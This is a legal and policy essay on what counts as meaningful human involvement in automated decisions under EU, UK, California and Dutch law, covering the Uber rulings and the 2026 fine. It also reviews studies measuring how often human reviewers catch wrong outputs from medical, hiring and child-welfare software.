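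The AEPD treats independence as a separate condition and names several pressures that can undermine it. An organisation that has invested in a system may discourage staff from questioning it or limit how many results they can dispute. Staff who dispute a result may also be harmed for doing so. The AEPD also counts reviewers' own deference to the system, which leads them to question it rarely or never. Its remedy is continuous review of the process, in some cases with more than one person checking.

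Open threats are probably less common than performance measures. Suppose a bank reviews the loans that went bad each year as part of a loan officer's appraisal. If it counts all the bad loans she approved, whether she followed the score or overrode it, the scheme narrowly passes, because she has as much reason to be careful when she agrees with the score as when she disagrees. If it counts only those she approved against the score, the scheme narrowly fails, because following the score is always the safe choice for her. Even the first scheme encourages her to refuse loans, since the bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

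### How California narrowed its rule

California's regulator, the CPPA, first proposed a much wider rule. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitate[d]" it, for instance by producing output that was "a key factor" in a person's decision. A loan officer who studied the whole file but gave the score great weight would have been using regulated technology. The draft's scope resembles the broad reading of the SCHUFA judgment.

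The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also tried to show with examples when software replaces human decision-making. In one, a business runs regressions in a spreadsheet to find what its best managers have in common, then searches its junior employees for the same characteristics to identify whom it will promote. The agency considered that this replaced human decision-making. In the other, which it considered did not, a manager uses a spreadsheet to combine the evaluation scores that colleagues gave each junior employee, then uses the totals to determine who gets promoted. The software could be the same in both cases, and the difference is whether it finds the criteria and picks the people or only does arithmetic for a manager.

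The final regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business with good human reviewers therefore falls outside the rules, which lawyers writing in the National Law Review call the "human involvement" exception. The CPPA also deleted the regulations' references to artificial intelligence. When a commenter worried that companies would escape the rules by calling their algorithms AI, the agency answered that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition.

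### The ICO's draft and what it changes

As of early December 2026, the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March is not yet final. The ICO's list of guidance in development, *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The earlier guidance remains available until then, and the new text will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The final version will come from the Information Commission, which took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced.

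There is no final wording to compare with the draft, but the draft differs from the ICO's earlier guidance. *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?* defined a solely automated process as one that "excludes any human influence on the outcome". Taken alone, that definition would have excluded a process with almost any human contribution. The same page also warned against token gestures and included the question of whether someone "weighs up and interprets" the result before applying it. The draft drops the phrase about any influence and describes solely automated decisions as those that "don't reflect real human control over the end result". It also adds the five criteria, the need to apply them to each person, and advice to record how the human was involved.

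In its recruitment report, the ICO maintains that Parliament only clarified a position its guidance already took. This is fair on rubber-stamping but less convincing on the rest of the position, because an employer reading the old guidance page would not have learned that spot checks were inadequate.

One of the examples the ICO rewrote concerns a factory worker's pay. In the old guidance, a system monitored the worker's productivity and set his pay from the data, and the ICO called the result solely automated. The AEPD still uses this version. In the new guidance, the system makes predictions about his productivity and sets his pay from those evaluations. The ICO presumably changed the example because an ordinary piece rate could be a fixed rule, like the "kill questions" in recruitment, and it does not treat applying such a rule as a decision. A worker whose pay depends on a plain count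 of his output may have lost protection through this change in what counts as a decision, although no human reviews his pay in either version.

### Profiling and the minister's power

Article 22A(2) of the UK statute imposes a duty to consider how far a decision rests on profiling. Article 22 of the GDPR has no equivalent. Parliament did not specify whether profiling should count for or against a finding of meaningful human involvement, or how heavily. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for reviewers to explain or challenge the result. It tells controllers to assess profiling critically, particularly where children's data are involved.

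On that view, the more a decision depends on profiling, the more a reviewer has to do. The HR manager can check a count of late arrivals against the rota in five minutes. If the system gives him a score for how reliable the employee is likely to be, he can check much less in that time, because he would need to know what went into the score and whether it suits her circumstances. The ICO classes the suitability scores common in recruitment as profiling, so the duty applies to hiring. But the duty only requires employers to consider the profiling and creates no presumption. An employer could consider it, decide that its managers coped well with it, and comply with Article 22A(2), but a court might still find the managers' involvement meaningless.

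The second feature is the minister's power under Article 22D to decide by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The government wanted this power because technology and public expectations change. Latham & Watkins' *Data Use and Access Bill* quotes the explanatory notes, which describe the power as a response to "constantly emerging technologies". A minister could use the power to strengthen protection, for example by specifying that a manager who confirms a batch of rejections with one click is not meaningfully involved in any of them.

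A minister could equally use the power to weaken the requirement. A critic in the Law Gazette, writing about an earlier bill with the same power, pointed out that a minister could deem a decision to have meaningful human involvement when no human had actively reviewed it. Parliament must approve any use of the power, which is a check, but a weaker one than requiring a new Act.

Under Article 22D, the minister's regulations about the safeguards may not amend Article 22C, which lists the four safeguards. This limit is weaker than it looks because it does not apply to regulations about human involvement. Article 22C covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, so a minister could remove the safeguards from a whole class of decisions by specifying that they have such involvement, without amending Article 22C.

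### Review in every case

Only the ICO has expressly addressed sampling. It requires a human to apply its criteria "every time they make a decision about a person", so a weekly sample like the bank team's does not count. California's text refers to a reviewer of "the decision", which suggests the same result but does not state it. The Spanish authority requires time for each decision, which also presupposes that someone looks at each one.

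The Dutch approach to risk selection and the ICO's draft could still differ over favourable results. Suppose a bank's software immediately approves every applicant with a high score and sends the rest to an officer, who reviews each one carefully before any refusal. The Dutch approach seems to allow this, since it focuses on what happens to the people the software flags. The ICO's draft does not exempt favourable decisions, and it lists "approving or refusing" access to a benefit or licence among decisions with legal effect. It also advises controllers to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently tell which people a decision significantly affects.

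Approved applicants may also have a complaint, for example if they were offered a smaller loan than they asked for or a higher rate, and a bank that reviews only refusals would not notice. The ICO's position places a fairly small burden on UK controllers, because automatic approvals are usually lawful there as long as the safeguards are in place. It would be more burdensome in the EU, where each automatic approval with a significant effect would need one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2).

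### Having the means to review and using them

A person can have the authority, training and time to review a decision without reviewing it. The regulators' texts mix requirements about these means with requirements about the review itself, and this produces the least visible disagreement between the regulators.

In its recruitment report, the ICO says the "critical question" is whether a human can exercise real influence over a decision and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, or simply applies the system's outcome without meaningful consideration. A manager can have the authority and competence to alter a decision and still apply the outcome without thinking. The ICO's red, amber and green case study shows that this is not meaningful involvement, because the "red" rejections failed the test despite the manager's training and access. The Working Party's guidelines lead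 to the same result for the clerk who approves everything.

One of California's three conditions also concerns conduct, since the reviewer has to review and analyse. The other two concern what the reviewer knows and may do, and the definition does not state how a business would show that the analysis took place. The ICO was stricter in 2019, warning that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. On that approach, an organisation with capable reviewers but no evidence of their work would be at risk. The 2026 draft is milder and advises controllers to keep a record.

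Under the draft, reviewers should also assess decisions so as to "ensure actual impact on the outcome". The ICO almost certainly does not mean that a reviewer must change the outcome, because in its attendance example the HR manager's involvement counts as meaningful even though he issues the warning that the clocking-in data pointed to. Taken literally, the phrase would disqualify an officer who studies a file for twenty minutes and agrees with the score, since the applicant gets the same answer the software would have given.

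## Power to change an outcome and actual influence on it

An officer who studies a loan file and then agrees with the score may or may not have been meaningfully involved, depending on what "meaningful" requires. On the power reading, a reviewer is meaningfully involved if she could have changed the outcome. On the influence reading, her review must have made a difference to it.

Both readings have some support in the legal texts. The UK's test for its intelligence services requires only the power to change the outcome, since an opportunity to reject the decision is enough. The Working Party's concern about employees without "actual influence on the result" suggests the influence reading, as does the need for "actual impact" in the ICO's draft.

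### The case for each reading

The power reading is much easier to apply. Before reviewing any applications, a bank can check whether its officers have authority to depart from the score, and so know which legal rules it has to follow. Lazcoz and de Hert report that some scholars, relying on a 2014 judgment of the German Federal Court about SCHUFA, seem to have thought that courts would accept even light-touch involvement. They disagree, because Article 22 would then protect almost nobody. The clerk who approves everything has the power to reject, but applicants gain nothing from that power.

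The influence reading deals with the clerk easily. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The rule protects people from serious decisions that software in effect takes alone.
2. If the outcome is the same as it would have been without the reviewer, software in effect took the decision alone.
3. A reviewer's involvement is meaningful only if it stops the software from in effect taking the decision alone.

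It follows that a review which leaves the outcome unchanged is not meaningful.

The history of the rule supports the premise about its purpose. Lazcoz and de Hert recount that when the European Commission explained the predecessor of Article 22 in 1992, it worried that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to the seemingly objective results of sophisticated software and so abdicate his own responsibilities. The last premise is nearly true by definition, at least in the UK, where the statute defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. So the argument depends on the premise about unchanged outcomes. That premise seems right for the clerk, because every applicant would get the same letter if the bank removed him.

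### A reviewer who rightly agrees every time

Now suppose an officer reviews 200 applications. She reads every file, compares the score with bank statements and telephones applicants when something looks odd. The software happens to be right about all 200, so she agrees with it every time. The bank could have removed her too without changing any outcome, so on the influence reading, none of these applicants had a human meaningfully involved in the decision.

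This is hard to accept. If the software is wrong about the 201st applicant and the officer corrects it, it would mean that only that applicant's decision had meaningful human involvement, although the officer treated all 201 applicants the same way. She could have influenced the first 200 decisions only by making a mistake. As the bank's software became more accurate, fewer decisions would have meaningful human involvement, and with perfect software no reviewer could be meaningfully involved. The bank also couldn't know which rules applied to an application until the officer had finished reviewing it.

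The premise about unchanged outcomes is therefore false. When two judges independently reach the same verdict, their agreement doesn't mean that one of them decided alone. Unlike the clerk's applicants, the officer's applicants also had a good chance that someone would catch any mistake.

The influence reading would still misclassify reviewers if it required only that they change some outcomes across a whole batch of decisions. The officer would fail because she changed none of the 200. A manager who reversed every fiftieth recommendation without reading it would pass.

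### Whether she would have changed a wrong output

Under a better test, a reviewer's involvement is meaningful if she would probably have corrected a wrong output and would probably have left a right one alone. The careful officer passes even though she changed nothing, while the clerk fails because he would have approved a wrong output as readily as a right one. The test has to include leaving right outputs alone, since otherwise a reviewer who reversed everything would pass.

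According to PPC Land, the Dutch data protection authority argued in its 2025 draft guidance that reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm's result and must use it when warranted. A reviewer can therefore comply without overruling any results if no case warrants it.

The test has to specify which errors count. No reviewer would notice every wrong output, and a human deciding without software makes mistakes too. A sensible standard would cover errors that a competent person could find with the evidence reasonably available, such as the repaid debt that still counted against our loan applicant. Even this standard may be too demanding for some systems. Lazcoz and de Hert quote the legal scholar Maja Brkan, who doubts that a human with limited capacity for data analysis could justify departing from a result based on complex relations across large datasets. A conscientious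 reviewer of such a system might fail the test through no fault of her own. That seems to me the right result, because a reviewer who cannot detect an error cannot protect the applicant from it, however hard she tries.

Other decisions have no clearly right answer, such as whether to give a driver with poor ratings another month. Here one can ask whether the reviewer would have decided differently if a relevant fact had been different, for example if the driver had a good explanation. This question also reflects another purpose of the rule. Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, whom Lazcoz and de Hert cite, trace the rule mainly to a fear that people would lose the ability to influence important decisions about them. People lack that ability if no explanation could change the reviewer's mind, however accurate the software is.

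The main drawback is the difficulty of proof. If the output was right, the file doesn't show what the reviewer would have done with a wrong one, so the evidence has to come from how reviewers behave across many cases.

### Why the override rate cannot settle it

The override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect. The Austrian employment service planned to monitor a similar figure. But answering the question about wrong outputs requires the error-catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change to the right result. The two rates can differ greatly.

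Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 yes-or-no outputs. System A is wrong in 20 cases. Its reviewers correct 18 of these errors and wrongly change 2 correct outputs. System B is wrong in 150 cases. Its reviewers correct 10 of these errors and wrongly change 10 correct outputs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong outputs fixed | 18 | 10 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 2 | 10 |
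| Override rate | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Error-catch rate | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% | 10 ÷ 150 = 6.7% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 − 18 + 2 = 4 | 150 − 10 + 10 = 150 |

Reviewers override 2% of outputs in both systems. System A's reviewers remove four-fifths of the errors. System B's reviewers leave the number of errors unchanged, because ten applicants gain from the review and ten others lose by it. Reversing 20 outputs at random would on average fix 3 and spoil 17, so these reviewers have some ability to recognise errors, but far too little to protect the 140 people affected by the errors they miss.

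The override rate can't distinguish the two systems because it depends on both the software's errors and the reviewers' decisions. Perfect reviewers would override 2% of System A's outputs and 15% of System B's. A regulator who sees 2% and doesn't know how many outputs were wrong cannot tell excellent review from nearly useless review. Setting a minimum rate would make matters worse. If the regulator demanded 5%, System A's reviewers would have to override at least 30 correct outputs, even if they also fixed all 20 wrong ones.

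The power reading doesn't distinguish between the systems either, because both sets of reviewers may have full authority. The influence reading also doesn't distinguish between them, because each set changed 20 outcomes.

The error-catch rate does not include correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reverse, so a test also has to count those. Reviewers who reversed every output of System A would catch all 20 errors but spoil 980 correct outputs. The rate is also an average, so it can be high even when reviewers neglect particular people. If the only errors among the lowest-scoring applicants were the two that System A's reviewers missed, those applicants may have had no real review, even though reviewers caught 90% of errors overall.

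A controller can calculate the override rate from its own logs, but to calculate the error-catch rate it needs to know which outputs were wrong. It usually doesn't, which is one reason to plant test cases with known errors. Ordinary records may not be enough. The careful officer, for example, met no wrong outputs, so she has no error-catch rate, and the logs don't distinguish her from the clerk.

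### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

Courts have so far had much less evidence than these figures provide. The best-known dispute about human review began with drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on three sets of claims, one concerning four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021), Uber accused drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app to identify the more expensive rides before accepting them.

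Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience. The team, it said, deactivated an account only if two employees agreed. The court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention, so the deactivations were not solely automated. Two of the four drivers still won access to the personal data behind the decision, because Uber had not told them what they were accused of (WageIndicator's *March 2021*).

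The court had not tested Uber's account. The drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, as Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments*. The three scholars nevertheless called the case "clear-cut", since a whole team took the decisions. In a separate case that year, the same rule worked against Uber. Uber did not appear, and the court ordered it in a default judgment to reverse the deactivation of other drivers, as Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing* reports. Neither judgment is good evidence of how Uber actually reviewed its drivers.

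Ola's case was simpler because, by its own explanation, no human intervened before its system imposed deductions and penalties for rides it classed as invalid (UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021)). The district court found that these penalties were automated decisions with a significant effect and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them.

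On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of Uber's review and held that the deactivations of three of the four drivers were solely automated. Uber again relied on its risk team and the protocols, which required employees to consider facts beyond the software's information. But it did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court said the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer.

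Two gaps in the evidence mattered. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its Krakow staff had (TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*). The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent (WageIndicator's *April 2023*).

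The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber said, without dispute, that it had interviewed him before deactivating his account. The court found that this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

These findings are difficult to reconcile with a pure power reading. Under Uber's two-person rule, either employee could have stopped a deactivation by disagreeing, yet Uber still lost. But the court did not adopt the strict influence reading either, because it accepted that a human had been involved in the fourth driver's case even though he lost his account despite the interview. Its approach fits best with asking whether the reviewers would have reached a different result in a different case. Examples of drivers who had persuaded the team not to block them permanently would have been evidence of that. However, the court didn't state such a test, and it may simply have decided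 that Uber had failed to prove its version of events.

The interview is weaker evidence than the outcome suggests. It shows that Uber had a chance to learn information the software lacked, but an employee can hold an interview with his mind already made up. The published summaries don't show that a good answer would have saved the driver's account. The court would have learned more from figures on how often Uber restored accounts after interviews, though even these would need some check on whether the restored drivers were the innocent ones.

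Because of the interview, the fourth driver had no right to an explanation. The appeal court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, considers this reading understandable but too narrow. He points out that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human finally takes, and that the person affected has an interest in understanding it in that case too. For the other three drivers, the court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything.

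Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review" and noted that the rulings concerned a few UK drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a further ruling against the company that October, with a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply.

### The 2026 fine on Uber

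On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling them enough about those decisions. The case began when a French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French regulator on behalf of 171 drivers. It went to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

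The fine covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The French regulator, CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority classed all these deactivations as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

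On fraud, the appeal court in 2023 examined the risk team's decisions to close drivers' accounts permanently, while the authority examined the temporary blocks that software imposed before any such decision. A company can therefore have humans meaningfully involved in a permanent deactivation and still break the rule by letting software cut off a driver's income while he waits for that decision.

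Uber disputes part of the finding. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it never automated any permanent deactivation. Uber also says that its policies let drivers dispute a suspension, but a dispute comes too late to count as human involvement. It calls the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021, a figure that covers one year of the period and leaves out the fraud suspensions.

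According to the European Data Protection Board's notice of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed, but there is no final judicial decision yet.

The fine was large, but it gives little guidance on how much review is enough. If nobody looked at a driver's case, then nobody could have changed the outcome, influenced it, or caught an error. The decision is then solely automated on every reading, and the authority did not need to choose between them. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land that a human being should have "looked at" these decisions first, but the clerk also looks at every application, so her statement does not settle whether the clerk's review is enough.

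The appeal might not answer the question either. Uber reportedly defends the temporary fraud blocks on the grounds that they were short, which bears on whether they affected drivers significantly, not on whether a human was involved. WIE International, the claimant in a pending Dutch collective action over pay and trip allocation, also alleges in its summary, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber's system decides without human intervention.

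The permanent deactivations for low ratings are more promising, because the authority and Uber disagree about whether anyone reviewed them. If Uber shows that employees did, the court may have to decide whether their review was meaningful. It would then need the kind of evidence that was missing in 2023, including what the employees knew about each driver beyond the rating and whether they ever kept a driver the software had marked for removal.

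## Evidence on whether reviewers catch wrong outputs

Reviewers catch some wrong outputs, but in most experiments they miss a large share. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians who were shown answers from medical software ended up with the right answer in only about a third of the cases where the software was wrong. Very experienced specialists sometimes do much better, and so do some staff who can check information the software did not use. A controller therefore can't assume that its reviewers catch errors just because they are qualified and free to disagree, nor can a court assume that they miss them.

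### How researchers measure automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two errors it causes. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by ordering an invasive test the patient does not need. The paper also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are.

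To test whether reviewers catch wrong outputs, researchers usually show them some outputs that the researchers know to be wrong and count how often reviewers accept them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion. This scoring can overstate the bias, because a trainee might have made the same mistake without the AI. A better design also records what people decide without the system, either by asking them first or by giving a comparison group no advice.

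Every study design needs a correct answer to compare the reviewer's decision with, and some decisions don't have one. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of fairness in hiring. The developer of a recruitment system and the employer using it may understand fairness differently, and it is unclear whether the developer's view binds the employer's reviewer. If nobody can say what the fair outcome was, it is hard to show that the system led the reviewer away from it.

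Even a well-measured error-catch rate cannot show that a review is legally sufficient, because no regulator has set a rate that reviewers must reach and laboratory conditions differ from those in a bank or hospital. Experimenters often make a third or half of the outputs wrong so that they have enough errors to study. Real systems usually err less often, and a reviewer who sees one error a week may be less alert than someone who sees several in an hour. But participants in an experiment have less reason to look carefully than a doctor with a real patient, because missing an error harms nobody. Most of the experiments also used models that are now outdated. Newer models make fewer errors, and those that remain may be harder to spot.

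Some of these differences would raise the rate at which reviewers catch wrong outputs and others would lower it, so a laboratory rate is a poor guide to the rate in any particular organisation. The experiments are more useful for testing assumptions, such as that trained staff with authority to disagree will notice wrong outputs.

### Doctors who saw wrong advice

In Chanda's experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA and could change their own. CORA is a system built on a large language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

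The physicians did worse after seeing a wrong answer from CORA, which that average does not show. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had answered 48 of those correctly before they saw its answer, but only 31 afterwards. When the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, the physician never found the right answer.

| | Decisions |
|---|---|
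| Wrong if physicians answer alone | 215 of 736 (29.2%) |
| Wrong if everyone simply accepts CORA's answer | 92 of 736 (12.5%) |
| CORA's wrong answers that physicians put right | 31 of 92 (33.7%) |
| CORA's correct answers that physicians rejected | 67 of 644 (10.4%) |
| Wrong after physicians reviewed CORA's answer | 92 − 31 + 67 = 128 of 736 (17.4%) |

Chanda and colleagues concluded that the physicians used judgment and did not simply defer, because they kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases. That is fair, but they gave up a correct answer in the other 17, about one case in three. Seeing the output made the physicians less accurate on the questions where it was wrong, which are the ones where applicants or patients would most need a reviewer. They had got 52% of these questions right on their own, but their error-catch rate was 34%.

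*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations with errors inserted in three of the cases, and 22 to receive recommendations without inserted errors. The physicians given faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. They named the right leading diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%.

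These averages include the three cases in which neither group was shown an error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the group offered faulty advice named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors. Some of those correct answers may have come from physicians who never saw the faulty advice, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

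All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them from being misled by wrong outputs. This is a further reason for caution about the Austrian ruling that relied partly on advisers' training.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), an earlier study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found even larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

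| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is an error-catch rate, and even the most experienced group caught fewer than half of the errors. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the gap between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions. Estimating that harm would require ratings of the same images with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they work with a real product.

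Experience made more difference in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none. For the scans with these false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers in each group, the unchanged figure for the very experienced readers could be partly luck, but the direction matches the mammography results.

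### Recruiters, lenders and child-welfare staff

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. In summer 2023, they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of these people, as if hiring them or lending to them. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

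About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic model about as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who worked without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair model, while those using the generic model discriminated against women and Italian applicants. Having complete authority to choose and knowing about the model's flaw were therefore not enough to protect the applicants.

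Yet they did not follow the AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Judged by the override rate alone, the reviewers would have looked independent, even though the model's bias was still changing whom they chose. The professionals also overrode the fair model in ways that suited their own preferences, so some overrides made the outcome less fair.

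In its summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission team that works on policy design, suggests that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The experiment supports this for the situation it created, in which a few euros depended on each choice and the "job" was adding up numbers. It is weaker evidence about real hiring, where a recruiter may meet the applicant and may have to defend a rejection. But interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that reviewers would not necessarily do better in a workplace. Those interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines.

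Evidence from real child-welfare decisions is more encouraging. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score from 1 to 20 for the hotline staff who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect the county should investigate. A technical fault, discovered later, had miscalculated some of the inputs, often by setting them to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have produced for 11,802 reports.

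Staff often noticed when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher and about 30% when it was not. The extra investigations also seem to have been justified. In the same range of scores, social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, but in only 15% of the other investigated cases. This comparison tests the staff's judgement against something other than the model's own corrected score.

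Staff were much worse at noticing scores that were too high. For families it scored as highest risk, the system labelled an investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They sent 66% of all families with this label for investigation, and 57% of those who had received it by mistake, so they had some ability to recognise wrong labels. Some investigations of wrongly labelled families may have been right for other reasons, such as what the caller had said.

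De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff caught so many of the low scores because they could still hear the call and look up the family's history in the county's records, where the correct information remained. The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The study examined past decisions, so it can't separate the effects of these conditions. But it supports the regulators who require reviewers to look beyond the system's data, because a reviewer who saw only the software's inputs would have seen the same false zeros.

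The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because correct data existed and staff knew where to find them. When a model draws a bad conclusion from accurate data, a reviewer can't find the error by checking the data.

### Whether people and software do better together

Reviewers who use software can make fewer errors than they would alone but more than the software would. In Chanda's experiment, the physicians made errors in 29.2% of decisions alone and 17.4% with CORA, but accepting every answer from CORA would have produced errors in 12.5%. The physicians corrected 31 wrong answers but rejected 67 correct ones, so their review added more errors than it removed.

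*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, went better. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

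A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the software is wrong. A less skilled reviewer gains more from the software on average but is less able to catch its errors, because she has to decide whether to trust an output she couldn't have produced herself. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar pattern. Suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but brought specialists no improvement. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. As software becomes more accurate, more reviewers will probably be worse at the task than the software they are checking.

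The meta-analysis is less informative about reviewers who have information the software lacks. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the models only characteristics that the recruiters and lenders could see. A recruiter could therefore improve on the model only by weighing the same facts better. The hotline staff in Allegheny County, by contrast, had information from the call itself, and a loan officer can telephone the applicant. Even if the officer is worse than the software at predicting repayment from a credit file, the officer may be the only one who can find out that the file is wrong.

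Comparing average accuracy also does not answer the legal question, because a decision does not become solely automated under Article 22 or its UK replacement just because the software alone would have been more accurate. But an organisation that presents its reviewers as protection against errors should know whether they remove more errors than they add.

### Explanations, warnings and other ways to change reliance

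Regulators expect reviewers to understand the output. Whether an explanation from the system helps depends on the kind of explanation and on who reads it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. One group received a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a third a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist assessed 20 real cases.

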